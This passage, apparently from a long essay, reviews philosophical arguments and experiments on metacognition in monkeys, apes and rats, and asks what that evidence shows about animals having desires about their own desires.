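They insist that a metacognitive process must be about another mental process, not just control it. Attention controls what we perceive, but nobody thinks that attending to a bird is thinking about one's perception of the bird. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers similarly distinguishes executive control from metarepresentation, which means representing a mental state as a mental state, and he recommends studying the two separately. The same distinction applies to desires, because one desire can override another without being about it, as when fear of a shock keeps a rat from food.

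In an earlier version of Carruthers's account, as Comstock describes it, the monkey has a weak belief that the pattern is dense and an equally weak belief that it is sparse. It strongly wants food and strongly wants to avoid a time-out. These beliefs and desires pull it equally towards pressing "dense" and away from it, and a mechanism that Carruthers calls a gatekeeper blocks both plans. Some critics replied that a mechanism that assesses beliefs and changes behaviour is itself metacognition. Comstock disagrees, and compares the gatekeeper to the metal strips in a thermostat, which respond to the temperature without being aware of it. He seems right, because the gatekeeper responds to the strength of the monkey's beliefs, but the monkey has no thought about how strong they are.

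Carruthers and Williams treat searching in a similar way. On their view, a monkey that looks for hidden food before choosing is only curious, though it seems to want to know where the food is. The content of its curiosity is a question, *where the food is*, and includes nothing about the monkey or its ignorance. They note that pigeons will accept less food to find out sooner whether any is coming, and few people would credit pigeons with thoughts about their own knowledge. If this is right, even the woman looking for her keys may have no wish about her own mind. Subias and colleagues also describe a version in which the feeling is anxiety, which an uncertain animal may respond to without being aware that it doesn't know the answer.

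Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment they helped to run with people. Autistic adults and a matched group of non-autistic adults did a decline-option task like the monkeys' and a second task in which they reported how confident they were. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the decline-option task but worse at reporting their confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. If both tasks drew on the same ability to monitor oneself, people who were good at one should have tended to be good at the other. Carruthers and Williams admit that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to think so.

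### Metacognition without thoughts about thoughts

Proust believes there are two kinds of self-monitoring, procedural and conceptual metacognition. Procedural metacognition relies on feelings, such as the feeling that one is about to remember a name or that trying is hopeless. These feelings depend on how the mental processing is going, such as how quickly something comes to mind or how many alternatives compete. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise says that they depend on the underlying neural activity and not on what the task is about. Proust thinks the brain learns which of these signs have accompanied success in the past and produces a feeling that guides the decision to continue or stop. This does not require the thought "I am uncertain", and she argues that monkeys, rats and young children have procedural metacognition. Conceptual metacognition is a separate and more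 demanding skill that uses beliefs about oneself and one's abilities.

The lack of correlation in the experiment with autistic adults partly fits this division. But Proust also thinks that people use their beliefs about themselves to interpret these feelings, so one might expect some connection between the two tasks.

Perner and Dienes object more generally that if metacognition is defined as monitoring and control, almost all behaviour counts as metacognition. When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts where your hand should be, compares this with where it is, and corrects the movement. A cat looking across a gap seems to gauge whether it can make the jump. Proust replies that metacognition controls activities aimed at getting information, and that it works through conscious feelings which the creature can act on or disregard. The cat's judgement would then not count, because the cat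 is trying to find out whether it can make the jump, not whether it knows enough to jump.

Proust's reply deals with most of the complaint, but it also shows how far metacognition is from a wish about one's desires. Wanting to eat, mate or flee is not an activity that aims at information, so even her definition, which is among the most generous to animals, does not cover their desires.

Proust sees much of her disagreement with Carruthers as a matter of terminology. He accepts that animals seek information for its own sake, and she accepts that feelings of uncertainty do not represent mental states as mental states. They still disagree about whether these feelings monitor how the animal's thinking is going. Carruthers thinks they only direct the animal towards things in the world.

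Carruthers and Williams mention that a creature could in principle have a thought about its own mental state without recognising it as a mental state, just as a person may think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest without realising that it is a bear. An animal with a persistent craving might likewise be aware of the craving and want it to stop without having the concept of a desire. So an animal that lacks the concept could still have second-order desires. But wanting the craving itself to stop is different from wanting whatever would satisfy it, and we can't tell from an animal's use of a decline option which of these it wants.

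Comstock argues that metacognition is always conscious, because nobody can think about their own thinking without being conscious of who is doing it. He suspects that what others call implicit metacognition is just cognition. He accepts that learned associations explain the early experiments but not the later ones, which used delayed feedback and changing tasks. Yet he doesn't conclude that the animals in the later experiments were metacognising, because people are poor judges of when they are doing it themselves. He proposes to train people to report their thoughts accurately, record what happens in their bodies and brains when they really do think about their thoughts, and then look for the same profile in animals. Nobody has such a profile yet. It would help to decide whether an animal is conscious of what it knows, but an animal could be conscious of forgetting a picture and still have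 no opinion about its desires.

### Rowlands on self-awareness without reflection

In *Are animals persons?*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands (2016) thinks discussions of animals have concentrated on the wrong kind of self-awareness, the *reflective* kind, in which you make yourself the object of a thought. For example, you see someone in a shop window whose trousers are on fire, and then you realise that it is you. Thoughts about your own beliefs and desires are also reflective. Rowlands assumes, for the sake of argument, that animals have no such thoughts.

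In *pre-reflective* self-awareness, you are aware of something else in a way that involves you. When you walk into a long meeting and notice an empty chair as somewhere to sit, you are thinking about the chair, but you notice it because you want to sit down and have a body that fits it. Similarly, a dog that meets another dog for the second time may find it familiar without thinking "I have seen this dog before". Roughly, an animal passes Rowlands's test for pre-reflective awareness if it has a state whose content is not about the animal itself, and any creature that had that state and could also think about its own mind would have to be at least disposed to think something about itself. The dog passes because, if it could think about its own mind, finding the other dog familiar would dispose it to think that it had seen that dog before.

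Rowlands argues that this is enough for personhood in John Locke's sense. Locke defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places, so what matters is that its mental life is unified. Rowlands thinks reflection can't unify it. Suppose four thoughts occur, about the blue sky, the coming rain, a boat trip and snorkelling, and we ask what makes them all yours. A fifth thought, that the other four belong together, would not help, because we would then have to ask what makes the fifth thought yours. Pre-reflective awareness avoids the problem because it is already part of each experience. Rowlands concludes that a great many animals are persons, though he acknowledges that others deny that a unified mental life is sufficient.

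Frankfurt is asking about the will, not about what holds a mind together, so a dog could have a unified mental life and still be a wanton.

Pre-reflective awareness would not be enough for Yudkowsky's clause either. If a dog that wanted a bone could think about its own mind, then by Rowlands's test it would be disposed to think "I want that bone". But we could not tell from that whether the dog would be glad or sorry to want it. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts could both think "I want the drug", though they have opposite feelings about wanting it. So we cannot work out from a dog's desires what sort of dog it would wish to be, even if we imagine it able to reflect.

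## Evidence from monkeys and apes

Most laboratory studies of self-monitoring in monkeys use rhesus macaques, which psychologists train at length to work at a screen. Apes get less training and fewer trials, and usually have to find food in a tube or under a cup. The standard tasks test whether an animal monitors what it sees, what it remembers, or whether it knows where something is, but not whether it monitors its own desires.

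### Declining a hard pattern

J. David Smith, David Washburn and their colleagues gave macaques the task with dense and sparse patterns described earlier. In *Are monkeys sensitive to informativeness* (2022), Reboul, Mascaro and colleagues reviewed the studies that gave this kind of task to both monkeys and people, and found that the two groups behaved very similarly. Both declined on the right sort of trial, though less often than would have earned them the most, and individuals varied a great deal. Subias and colleagues mention that some never declined.

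Smith's group also ran versions with delayed feedback, in which the monkey got all the food and time-outs for a set of trials together. Subias and colleagues count these versions among the evidence against simple learned associations. But a monkey that once had immediate feedback could still be using what it learned then.

Michael Beran and colleagues used capuchins, a South American monkey, to test whether the decline symbol might just label a middle category. In one version of the task, a third symbol meant "intermediate" and earned food when correct. In the other, it meant declining and earned nothing. The capuchins used the "intermediate" symbol well but hardly ever declined, even when mistakes brought a penalty. Subias and colleagues conclude that macaques, which do decline, are probably not just labeling a middle category. Their conclusion is reasonable but not decisive, because the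 two symbols differed in reward as well as meaning.

Smith's group also used lists of pictures. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes two nine-year-old rhesus monkeys that saw a series of pictures, then a single picture, and answered "there", "not there" or "don't know". People usually recognise the first and last pictures in a list and are less sure about the middle ones, and the monkeys' answers followed a similar pattern. This is harder to explain by visible cues than the results with the dense and sparse patterns, because a picture from the middle of a list looks no more difficult than one from the end.

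With the patterns, a monkey monitors at most how sure it is of what it sees, and with the lists it monitors whether it has seen a picture before.

### Choosing before the test appears

In the best-known memory experiment, the monkey decides, before seeing a test, whether to take it. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, trained two male rhesus monkeys to look at a picture, wait, and then pick the same picture out of several. After the wait, the monkey could take or decline the test on two-thirds of the trials, and had to take it on the rest. A right answer earned the monkey's favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a small guaranteed reward (Times Higher Education).

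Griffin reports in *Animals know more than we used to think*, a commentary on the experiment, that the monkeys almost always took the test after waits of 15 to 30 seconds. After two to four minutes, one monkey always declined and the other declined much more often than after the shorter waits.

These results alone could mean that the monkeys had learned to decline after a long wait. The forced trials help to rule this out. Suppose that after two minutes a monkey still remembers the picture on 40 trials out of 100 and always gets those right. On the other 60 it guesses among four pictures and gets 15 right. If it has to take every test, it will score 55%. If it declines half the tests just because of the long wait, it will still score about 55% on the rest, since it will have forgotten the picture equally often on those. But if it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will score 100% on the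 tests it takes. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so they were not relying only on the length of the wait.

The monkeys seem to have used the presence or absence of a memory of one picture. As Carruthers and Williams argue, a monkey could do this without representing the memory as a memory.

Hampton tested only two animals, but later experiments support his result. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested six monkeys and found that they carried the decline response over to new versions of the test. In such experiments, monkeys also decline more often when they have seen no picture to remember. Washburn and colleagues disrupted one monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and it still declined appropriately. Subias and colleagues think this rules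 out external cues, though only for that monkey.

Monkeys judge their own memory less well before a test than during it. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which macaques could decline a test and see the picture again, and they were less accurate when they had to decide before the test appeared. Hampton (2019) agrees that these judgements improve a monkey's accuracy more when the test is in view. This is probably because the right picture feels familiar, but only once it appears. But *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, a recent study of six males, found accurate judgements before and during the test, both in tasks that favoured familiarity and in tasks that required the monkey to keep the picture in mind.

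### Betting on an answer

In another design, the monkey answers first and then shows how confident it is. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper about an arctic fox, describes the version that Kornell, Son and Terrace used with rhesus monkeys. The monkey saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine on the screen. After answering, it touched one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The low-confidence symbol brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones, which suggests they were monitoring whether their answers were correct.

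Monkeys and people also make similar mistakes about their own accuracy. Ferrigno and colleagues gave macaques a matching test with high-contrast and low-contrast pictures. The contrast did not affect how often the monkeys were right, but it changed how much they were willing to bet. Subias and colleagues regard this as good evidence that monkeys and people judge confidence in similar ways, since a monkey that had only learned how often each kind of picture led to a reward would have had no reason to bet differently. But the result also suggests that the monkeys were not reading their memories directly, because how easily they could see the picture seems to have influenced their bets.

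Hampton and Hampstead observed a monkey that, without being trained to, showed signs of frustration after it failed a memory test but before it received any feedback. Unlike a bet, frustration is an unfavourable attitude, so it might be a small step towards wishing to be different if the monkey minded forgetting the picture. But the monkey had probably just lost its chance of a reward, and we don't know whether it only minded losing the food.

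### Silencing parts of the frontal cortex

If metamemory, the monitoring of one's own memory, is different from memory itself, it should be possible to impair the monitoring and leave the memory intact. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues did this with two macaques in 2017, in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*.

*Macaque brains judge confidence of own memory* (University of Tokyo, 2017) describes a test in which a monkey saw four pictures, one after another. Then a picture appeared with a "not seen" symbol, and the monkey had to touch the picture if it had been in the list and the symbol if it hadn't. The monkey then bet on its answer. A high bet brought a large reward only if the answer was right, and a low bet brought a small reward either way.

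The researchers needed a measure of how well the bets matched the answers that did not simply reflect how good the monkey's memory was. They used the phi coefficient, which is calculated from a table of four numbers. Here are some invented figures for 100 trials:

| | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49 | 21 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 21 |

To find phi, multiply the two numbers that show good betting (49 and 21), subtract the product of the other two (21 and 9), and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

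φ = (49 × 21 − 21 × 9) / √(70 × 30 × 58 × 42) ≈ 0.37

A monkey that bet high whenever it was right and low whenever it was wrong would have a phi of 1. If the monkey still got 70 answers right but bet high 60% of the time whatever the answer, it would bet high on 42 of its 70 right answers and 18 of its 30 wrong ones. Phi would then be 0, although the monkey's memory would be as good as before.

The researchers scanned the monkeys' whole brains during the task and compared high-bet with low-bet trials. One region of the frontal cortex, in or near area 9, was more active when the monkeys were confident about one of the first three pictures. Another, in area 6, was more active when they were confident about the last picture.

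This showed only a correlation, so the researchers injected each place with muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses nerve cells. They ran nine sessions for each place and compared performance before and after the injection. With the first place suppressed, the monkeys' bets matched their answers less well for the first three pictures, but the change was not significant for the last picture or for pictures that had not been in the list. With the second place suppressed, only the bets about the last picture became significantly worse. Injections of salt water had no effect at either place. In all these conditions, the monkeys recognised the pictures about as well as before.

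The monkeys don't seem to have used their reaction times as a cue. They took longer over wrong answers, but when right and wrong answers are considered separately, they were no slower before low bets than before high ones. In a later experiment by Cai and colleagues, which Subias and colleagues review, monkeys began to rely on their reaction times only after the researchers disrupted part of the frontal cortex. This suggests that they normally had a better cue and used their reaction times when they lost it.

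Each injection affected bets on only some of the pictures. This counts against an explanation that Carruthers and Williams might offer, that the drug impaired the monkeys' handling of risk, because a general impairment should have affected bets on all the pictures. It seems more likely that the monkeys lost access to information about how good a particular memory was. This is strong evidence for monitoring in Proust's sense, although it comes from only two animals. It is not evidence that the monkeys represented their memories *as* memories, because a brain could use one signal to recognise a picture and another to set a bet without the animal having any thought about remembering.

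In each case the monitored state was a memory of having seen, or not seen, a picture, and the ability to monitor it may not extend to other states. Subias and colleagues report that macaques' confidence judgements are more consistent within memory tasks or within perceptual tasks than between the two. If monitoring memory does not carry over smoothly to monitoring perception, we have little reason to expect it to carry over to hunger or fear.

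### Looking into the tube

Most studies of apes have used versions of the tube task mentioned earlier, which Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced in 2001. Sometimes the ape watches the experimenter hide the food, and sometimes a barrier blocks its view. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all bend down to look through the tubes more often when they haven't seen where the food went. But individuals vary a good deal. In Call and Carpenter's study, three of the six chimpanzees and one of the three orangutans looked more than they needed to.

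In a later study, Call tested whether apes simply search until they see food and then take it. He sometimes shook the tube that held the food to make it rattle, and the apes that could use the sound to find the food looked less. When looking took more effort, apes cut down on the looks they didn't need but kept looking when they hadn't seen the food hidden. An ape that was only searching for food would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

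The apes looked more when the food was better, even when they had seen where it went. This is evidence against another explanation, that an ape looks because no tube attracts it strongly enough to make it choose. If that were right, better food should make it choose faster and look less. Call compares the apes to a traveller who knows he has packed his passport but checks again because so much depends on it. Subias and colleagues point out that apes may also just enjoy looking at good food.

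Subias and colleagues tested this second suggestion themselves, on free-ranging Japanese macaques. They offered the monkeys a single tube containing food that the monkeys couldn't reach straight away. The monkeys looked inside even though there was nothing to find out, and they looked more when the food was better. But the monkeys that had looked unnecessarily most often when there were four tubes looked least when there was only one. The pleasure of looking therefore can't be the whole explanation.

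Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos wanted to know whether monkeys would look for information without any training. Scientific American reports that they watched 120 semi-wild rhesus monkeys search for food in a single tube or in two tubes arranged in a V. Half of the monkeys had seen the experimenter place the food. With the two tubes, a monkey could go straight to the far end of one or first stop at the point of the V, where it could see into both. Monkeys that had seen the food placed tended to go directly to the correct tube, and those that hadn't tended to stop at the point and look. Each monkey had only one trial, so it couldn't have learned from earlier trials which response got food. However, Subias and colleagues don't think this experiment is strong evidence on its own, because a monkey that didn't know where to go might have approached the middle by default.

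In these tasks, an animal monitors whether it knows where the food is. It looks because it wants the food, a desire the experimenters take for granted.

The results are weaker when apes have to decide before a memory test whether to take it. Suda-King and colleagues hid two grapes under one of several cups and let orangutans and gorillas take a single sure grape instead. The apes took the sure grape more often when they lacked the information to find the other two. But when they had to choose before the memory test, only one orangutan and one gorilla avoided the tests they were likely to fail. Chimpanzees did better when they had to act on their confidence after answering. Beran and colleagues gave them a memory test on a computer, after which they had to walk to another place to collect the food before it arrived. They set off more often after right answers than after wrong ones, as if they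 were monitoring whether they had answered correctly.

Some other primates do worse. Capuchins looked into transparent tubes, where they could already see the food, and into bent tubes, where looking was useless. In a later study, three of five capuchins looked significantly less when they had seen the food being hidden. The one study of lemurs found no sign of self-monitoring, though the task may not have suited them. In December 2024, Subias and colleagues described a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, but considered the evidence on capuchins still unclear. Researchers still disagree about whether this ability should be called metacognition.

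Reboul and colleagues' own experiment shows why researchers remain cautious about new results. They gave Guinea baboons a cue, then let them either guess which of several shapes would bring food or wait for the answer. The fourteen baboons that completed the first experiment guessed more often when the cue narrowed the choice. But when the researchers rewarded only 70% of correct guesses, the baboons no longer did this. They still responded faster after an informative cue when they waited, but their readiness to guess had depended heavily on the rewards.

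### Reasons to doubt what one believes

A chimpanzee that looks into a tube is getting information it lacks. It would be more impressive if the chimpanzee could question whether it had good reason for something it already believed. Frankfurt thought that a person needs rational capacities to become critically aware of her will, so an animal that could evaluate its own beliefs might have part of what it needs to evaluate its desires.

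O'Madagain and colleagues gave chimpanzees and children a choice between two boxes that held rewards of different sizes. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show a second view through lenses that made the smaller reward look bigger and the bigger one look smaller. When this view conflicted with their choice, chimpanzees and five-year-olds peeked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. In another version, a partner who had seen the contents pointed to the other box. Children of both ages then tended to check, while the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. The chimpanzees seem to have been monitoring whether their belief about the rewards was still secure, though they may have looked only because they had become uncertain again.

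Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó argue for a stronger conclusion in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (2024). In *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (2026), Niederl and Virányi sympathise with Melis and Monsó's aim but reject their evidence. They explain the argument in terms of reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing or believing something. For example, the fact that a building is on fire is a reason to leave it. An animal may run from a fire without grasping that the fire is a *reason* to run, and sceptics doubt that we could ever tell whether it grasps this.

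Melis and Monsó think we could tell whether animals can treat reasons as reasons from how they respond when a piece of evidence loses its value. Suppose a friend tells you that it is raining. Seeing dry streets and a clear sky would give you an overriding defeater, which is evidence that she is wrong. Learning that she is often wrong about the weather would give you an undermining defeater. You would have no evidence that it is dry, but you could no longer rely on what she said. Because an undermining defeater concerns the value of your evidence and not the weather, Melis and Monsó argue that you can respond to it properly only by evaluating your evidence. An animal that responds to undermining defeaters must therefore be able to treat reasons as reasons.

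Melis and Monsó cite an experiment by Takaoka and colleagues in which a person first pointed dogs reliably to the container with food, then sometimes pointed to an empty one, and then became reliable again. In the last phase the dogs tended not to follow that person's pointing, but they did follow a new person's. Perhaps they had concluded that the first person was unreliable. Melis and Monsó also cite an experiment by Krachun and colleagues, who put a large and a small grape in boxes with lenses that reversed their apparent sizes. After a few disappointing choices, chimpanzees started to choose the grape that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó suggest that the chimpanzees were guided by the thought that a grape only *seemed* big.

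Niederl and Virányi reply that simple learning would produce the same behaviour. The dogs had gone to an empty container several times after this person pointed, so the link between the person's pointing and food could have weakened. The chimpanzees could have learned to avoid the bigger-looking grape in the box because avoiding it got them the bigger one. When experimenters test an animal with a source it has repeatedly found wrong, a learned association explains its distrust as well as reflection on evidence does. Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem.

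Niederl and Virányi extend the complaint to *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (Schleihauf, Engelmann and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Schleihauf's group gave chimpanzees evidence and then further evidence that counted against it, and concluded from the animals' responses that they revise their beliefs rationally. Niederl and Virányi object that the later evidence overrode the earlier evidence without undermining it. For example, a chimpanzee might hear a rattle in a box and take it for food. If it then sees that the box is empty, it can forget about the rattle and go by what it sees. If it instead sees a stone fall out, it has to work out that the rattle was a poor sign of food, though there may still be food inside. Only the second case would require it to assess its evidence. Niederl and Virányi's objection, made briefly in a footnote, concerns what the study shows about reflection.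 Even if they are right, the chimpanzees may have changed their beliefs for good reasons.

The Acquisition Problem seems a sound objection to the experiments with dogs and grapes, but it doesn't show that animals can't reflect on evidence, since people also learn whom to distrust by being misled. Niederl and Virányi suggest letting an animal that has never been misled watch how others respond to an unreliable informant. This might be difficult with chimpanzees, because O'Madagain's chimpanzees took no notice of a partner who disagreed with them.

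Niederl and Virányi's other suggestion concerns action. An animal can reach food through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one, and at first has no reason to prefer either. Then a competitor starts watching, and the opaque tunnel becomes the better choice. The experimenters would have taught the animal about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, so if it chose the opaque tunnel the first time, it could not have learned to do so in that situation. Niederl and Virányi think it would be responding to a higher-order reason, because the competitor's presence changes whether the tunnel's opacity matters. But the animal might only work out that the competitor can't see it in the opaque tunnel, which is a single reason about the world and requires no thought about reasons.

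Even on the more generous interpretation, the animal would not be evaluating its desire for the food. It could judge well which facts count in favour of choosing a tunnel without ever considering whether it wanted to desire the food so much.

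## Evidence from rats and birds

Humans and macaques share an ancestor that lived about 25 million years ago, so self-monitoring might have evolved only in our own branch of the primates. Our last common ancestor with rats lived about 80 million years ago. If rats have the ability too, it would probably be at least that old, as Templer (2019) points out in *Slow Progress with the Most Widely Used Animal Model*. Birds are even more distantly related to us than rats are.

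### Rats that could decline a sound test

Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, claimed to show for the first time that rats know when they don't know an answer. They adapted Hampton's experiment with macaques, using sounds instead of pictures. A rat heard a burst of noise and had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. The short noises lasted 2 to 3.62 seconds and the long ones 4.42 to 8, so the noises near 4 seconds were the hardest to classify. Before the levers appeared, the rat poked its nose into one of two lit holes, either to take the test or to decline it. On a third of the trials, only the hole for taking the test was lit, so the rat could not decline. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer none, and declining three.

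According to Crystal's *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019), the rats declined hard tests more often than easy ones. They were also less accurate on hard tests, and their accuracy fell more when they had to take the test than when they had chosen to.

These results came from three of the eight rats. The other five took the test about 98% of the time when they could have declined. Foote and Crystal thought these five had not learned what the holes were for, and counted them neither for nor against metacognition. A LessWrong post, also called *Metacognition in the Rat*, gives a simpler explanation. A rat that is right with probability *p* earns 6*p* pellets on average by taking the test, and 3 by declining. With two levers, even a blind guess is right half the time, so declining never earns more on average, and it made sense for the five rats to take the test almost every time.

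According to the blogger's reading of the published charts, the three rats that did decline tests were right on about 75% of the hardest tests they chose to take, but on just under 50% of those they had to take. Given the choice, they declined 15%, 45% and 70% of the hardest tests, or about 43% on average. So out of 100 hard tests, they would have taken 57 and got about 43 right. Guessing on the other 43 would have added about 21 right answers, for a total of 64%. Their actual score on forced tests was well below that, so their choice of which tests to decline can explain only part of the gap. The rest may be chance, since there were only three rats, or something about the forced trials may have put them off.

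The post also suggests that the rats sorted the noises into three categories, pressing one lever for "short", the other for "long", and declining for "medium". Beran's group had the same worry about monkeys. Three categories would explain why two of the rats declined 20% and 40% of the easiest tests, although they almost never got those wrong when they had to take them. A 2-second noise might sometimes seem medium, but it would never seem long. The blogger thinks the three categories also explain the low score on forced tests, because a rat that judged a noise to be medium could only guess. But by the earlier arithmetic, guessing on those trials alone would still leave the rats at about 64%.

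### A decline response with a constant pull

A year after the rat experiment, J. David Smith and his colleagues, who had done much of the work on macaques, published a model that reproduces both of its main findings without any self-monitoring. In the model, each response has a certain strength, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest. The pull of "short" is greatest for the shortest noise and fades as the noise gets longer, and the pull of "long" does the reverse. Declining has a modest pull that is the same for every noise, because it always brings food. Here are some invented strengths for the eight noises:

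| How long the noise seems | Pull of "short" | Pull of "long" | Pull of declining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 100 | 8 | 40 | Short |
| 2.4 seconds | 70 | 12 | 40 | Short |
| 3.0 seconds | 49 | 17 | 40 | Short |
| 3.6 seconds | 34 | 24 | 40 | Decline |
| 4.4 seconds | 24 | 34 | 40 | Decline |
| 5.4 seconds | 17 | 49 | 40 | Long |
| 6.6 seconds | 12 | 70 | 40 | Long |
| 8.0 seconds | 8 | 100 | 40 | Long |

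A rat's impression of how long a noise lasts varies from trial to trial. Suppose the experimenters play the 3.6-second noise, which counts as short, 100 times, and it seems to last 3.0 seconds on 30 trials, 3.6 on 35, 4.4 on 25 and 5.4 on 10. A rat that can decline the test will do so on the 60 trials when the noise seems to last 3.6 or 4.4 seconds. It will take the other 40 tests and get 30 right, or 75%. A rat that has to take every test will press whichever lever has the stronger pull, and will get 65% right. The 2-second noise hardly ever seems longer than 3 seconds, so the rat will hardly ever decline it and will almost always be right. In the model, therefore, rats decline hard tests more often and are more accurate on tests they choose to take, although nothing in the table represents the rat's uncertainty.

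The raisin-counting monkey described earlier had learned what reward each kind of pattern brought, so experimenters could defeat its strategy by delaying feedback. This rat has learned nothing specific about the noises near 4 seconds. Crystal argues that the model therefore also explains experiments with delayed and scrambled feedback. He thinks it explains Hampton's results with macaques too, including the trials in which the monkeys saw no picture, if the fading strength of a memory takes the place of the sounds.

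Le Pelley reproduced both the rat results and Hampton's with a model based on ordinary associative learning. In *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) questioned whether the usual criteria, including better accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones, are enough to establish metacognition.

Crystal had thought that the field had found a pattern only metacognition could explain, but Smith's model persuaded him that it hadn't. He now wants researchers to build explicit models of metacognition as well, and to look for a result that those models predict and the simpler ones don't. This is sensible, though a model that can reproduce an animal's behaviour may still be wrong about how the animal produces it.

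Foote and Crystal looked for such a result. They gave rats the same sounds, but on some trials the rats could choose to hear the noise again before answering. On other trials, they had to answer at once or had to hear the noise again. Foote and Crystal reasoned that a rat's attention varies. If a rat can tell when it is attending badly, it will ask for a repeat mainly then, while forced repeats will come at good and bad moments alike. On hard noises, it should therefore do better after a forced repeat than after one it asked for. The simpler model did not predict this difference.

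In her doctoral thesis, *Play It Again*, Foote (2010) reported that the rats did better after forced repeats and concluded that they had metacognition. When she and Crystal published the experiment two years later, they wrote that other parts of the data did not fit, and that the results cast doubt on their earlier claim about rats. Templer adds that fewer than half of the rats showed the predicted difference, and that they did not ask for repeats more often when the noise was hard.

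### Rats that remember an odour

Templer and her colleagues got clearer results in 2017 by using smells, which suit rats better than sounds or lights. A rat smelled a sample odour and, after a delay, had to find the same odour among four cups. According to WGBH's *From Rats to Humans, a Brain Knows When It Can't Remember* (2017), the correct cup held a whole Froot Loop, a ring of sweetened breakfast cereal, and a wrong choice earned nothing. The rat could decline the test by choosing a clearly marked extra cup, which always held a quarter of a Froot Loop.

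A rat that had completely forgotten the odour would find the right cup by chance one time in four, so guessing earned it a quarter of a Froot Loop on average, the same as declining. But declining guaranteed the reward and saved the rat the search, and the rats generally declined when they had forgotten.

In *Testing for Metacognitive Responding Using an Odor-based Delayed Match-to-Sample Test in Rats*, Lee, Preston and colleagues (2018) adjusted the delays so that a rat would be right on 40% to 70% of its tests, because a rat that never forgets has no reason to decline a test. The rats could decline on two-thirds of the trials, and they had to decide before they encountered the four cups.

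All nine rats did better on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. The researchers then changed the conditions so that cues the rats might have learned would no longer help. They gave some tests with no sample odour, some with the sample presented several times, and some after a longer or shorter delay. The rats declined tests more often when their memory was weak or absent, and less often when the researchers had strengthened it. The tests without a sample are particularly useful because the rats could not have used the length of the delay to tell that there was nothing to remember.

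Templer takes this as evidence that rats internally assess how strong a memory is. An earlier experiment by Yuki and Okanoya also supported this, since rats that had to remember a position declined the test more often when they hadn't seen one. But the evidence came from only two rats, and only when the test had six possible answers. With two possible answers, they did not use the decline option well.

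Smith's model might still account for the odour results, if Crystal is right that it explains Hampton's very similar experiment. In the model, an animal declines when the pull of a remembered item drops below the constant pull of declining, so the strength of the memory determines what the animal does, as Templer says. Templer counts an animal as metacognitive if it uses such an internal cue, whether or not it is conscious of doing so. Crystal wants evidence of a further process that monitors the memory. They could therefore agree about everything the nine rats did and still disagree about whether to call it metacognition.

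Rats don't always act as if they know what they will need to remember. Iwasaki and Taniuchi (2023), in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, gave four rats two tasks in different areas. In one area, a cue to the food disappeared before the test, so the rats had to study it beforehand. In the other, the cue stayed in view. Even after extensive training, the rats explored no more in the first area.

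In the same year, Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara (2023), in *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, found that rats do check when they lack information they need immediately. Their rats had to keep responding at a hole in one wall and then cross to the opposite side at the right time. They couldn't judge the time from the hole, so they looked back to see whether it had come. A rat may only want to know whether to go yet, which Carruthers and Williams would call curiosity about the world. The four rats in the other experiment had to anticipate that they would lack something later, which is harder.

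### Waiting as a measure of confidence

Researchers can also measure a rat's confidence by how long it will wait for its reward. After making a choice, the rat can wait for food or give up and start a new trial. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that rats' waiting times followed their accuracy in a visual task far more closely than their reaction times did.

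A simple calculation shows why waiting should depend on confidence. Suppose that food arrives at some random time within ten seconds if the answer was right, and never arrives if it was wrong. A rat that is 90% sure at the start becomes less hopeful with every second that brings no food. After *t* seconds, the chance that it was right is

0.9(1 − *t*/10) / [0.9(1 − *t*/10) + 0.1]

which drops to one half after about 8.9 seconds. If the rat was only 60% sure at the start, its chance drops to one half after about 3.3 seconds. A rat that leaves when the odds are even will therefore wait more than twice as long when it was surer.

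However, the calculation includes only the chance of getting food. In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, rats and people learned that one option was rewarded more often than another, and spent longer trying to collect the reward after choosing that option. The researchers treat this time as a measure of how much reward the subject expects. A rat could learn which option is rewarded more often without considering whether it had chosen well. The visual task is better evidence because the rat's expectation there depends on how well it has just seen something, but it is still an expectation of food.

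*Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review article, describes a study in which researchers recorded from single neurons in rats and claimed that some encode the animal's confidence in its decision. The researchers who measured waiting in the visual task also inhibited two brain areas in rats, the anterior cingulate cortex and the basolateral amygdala. They modified cells in these areas to respond to a drug that quiets them, then gave the drug before some sessions. They concluded that the two areas contribute to waiting in different ways.

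Experiments like these can show that a rat's brain computes something like the probability of being right, and can identify which areas use the result. Like Miyamoto's experiments on macaques, they don't show that the animal has any thought about its own confidence.

### Pigeons and crows

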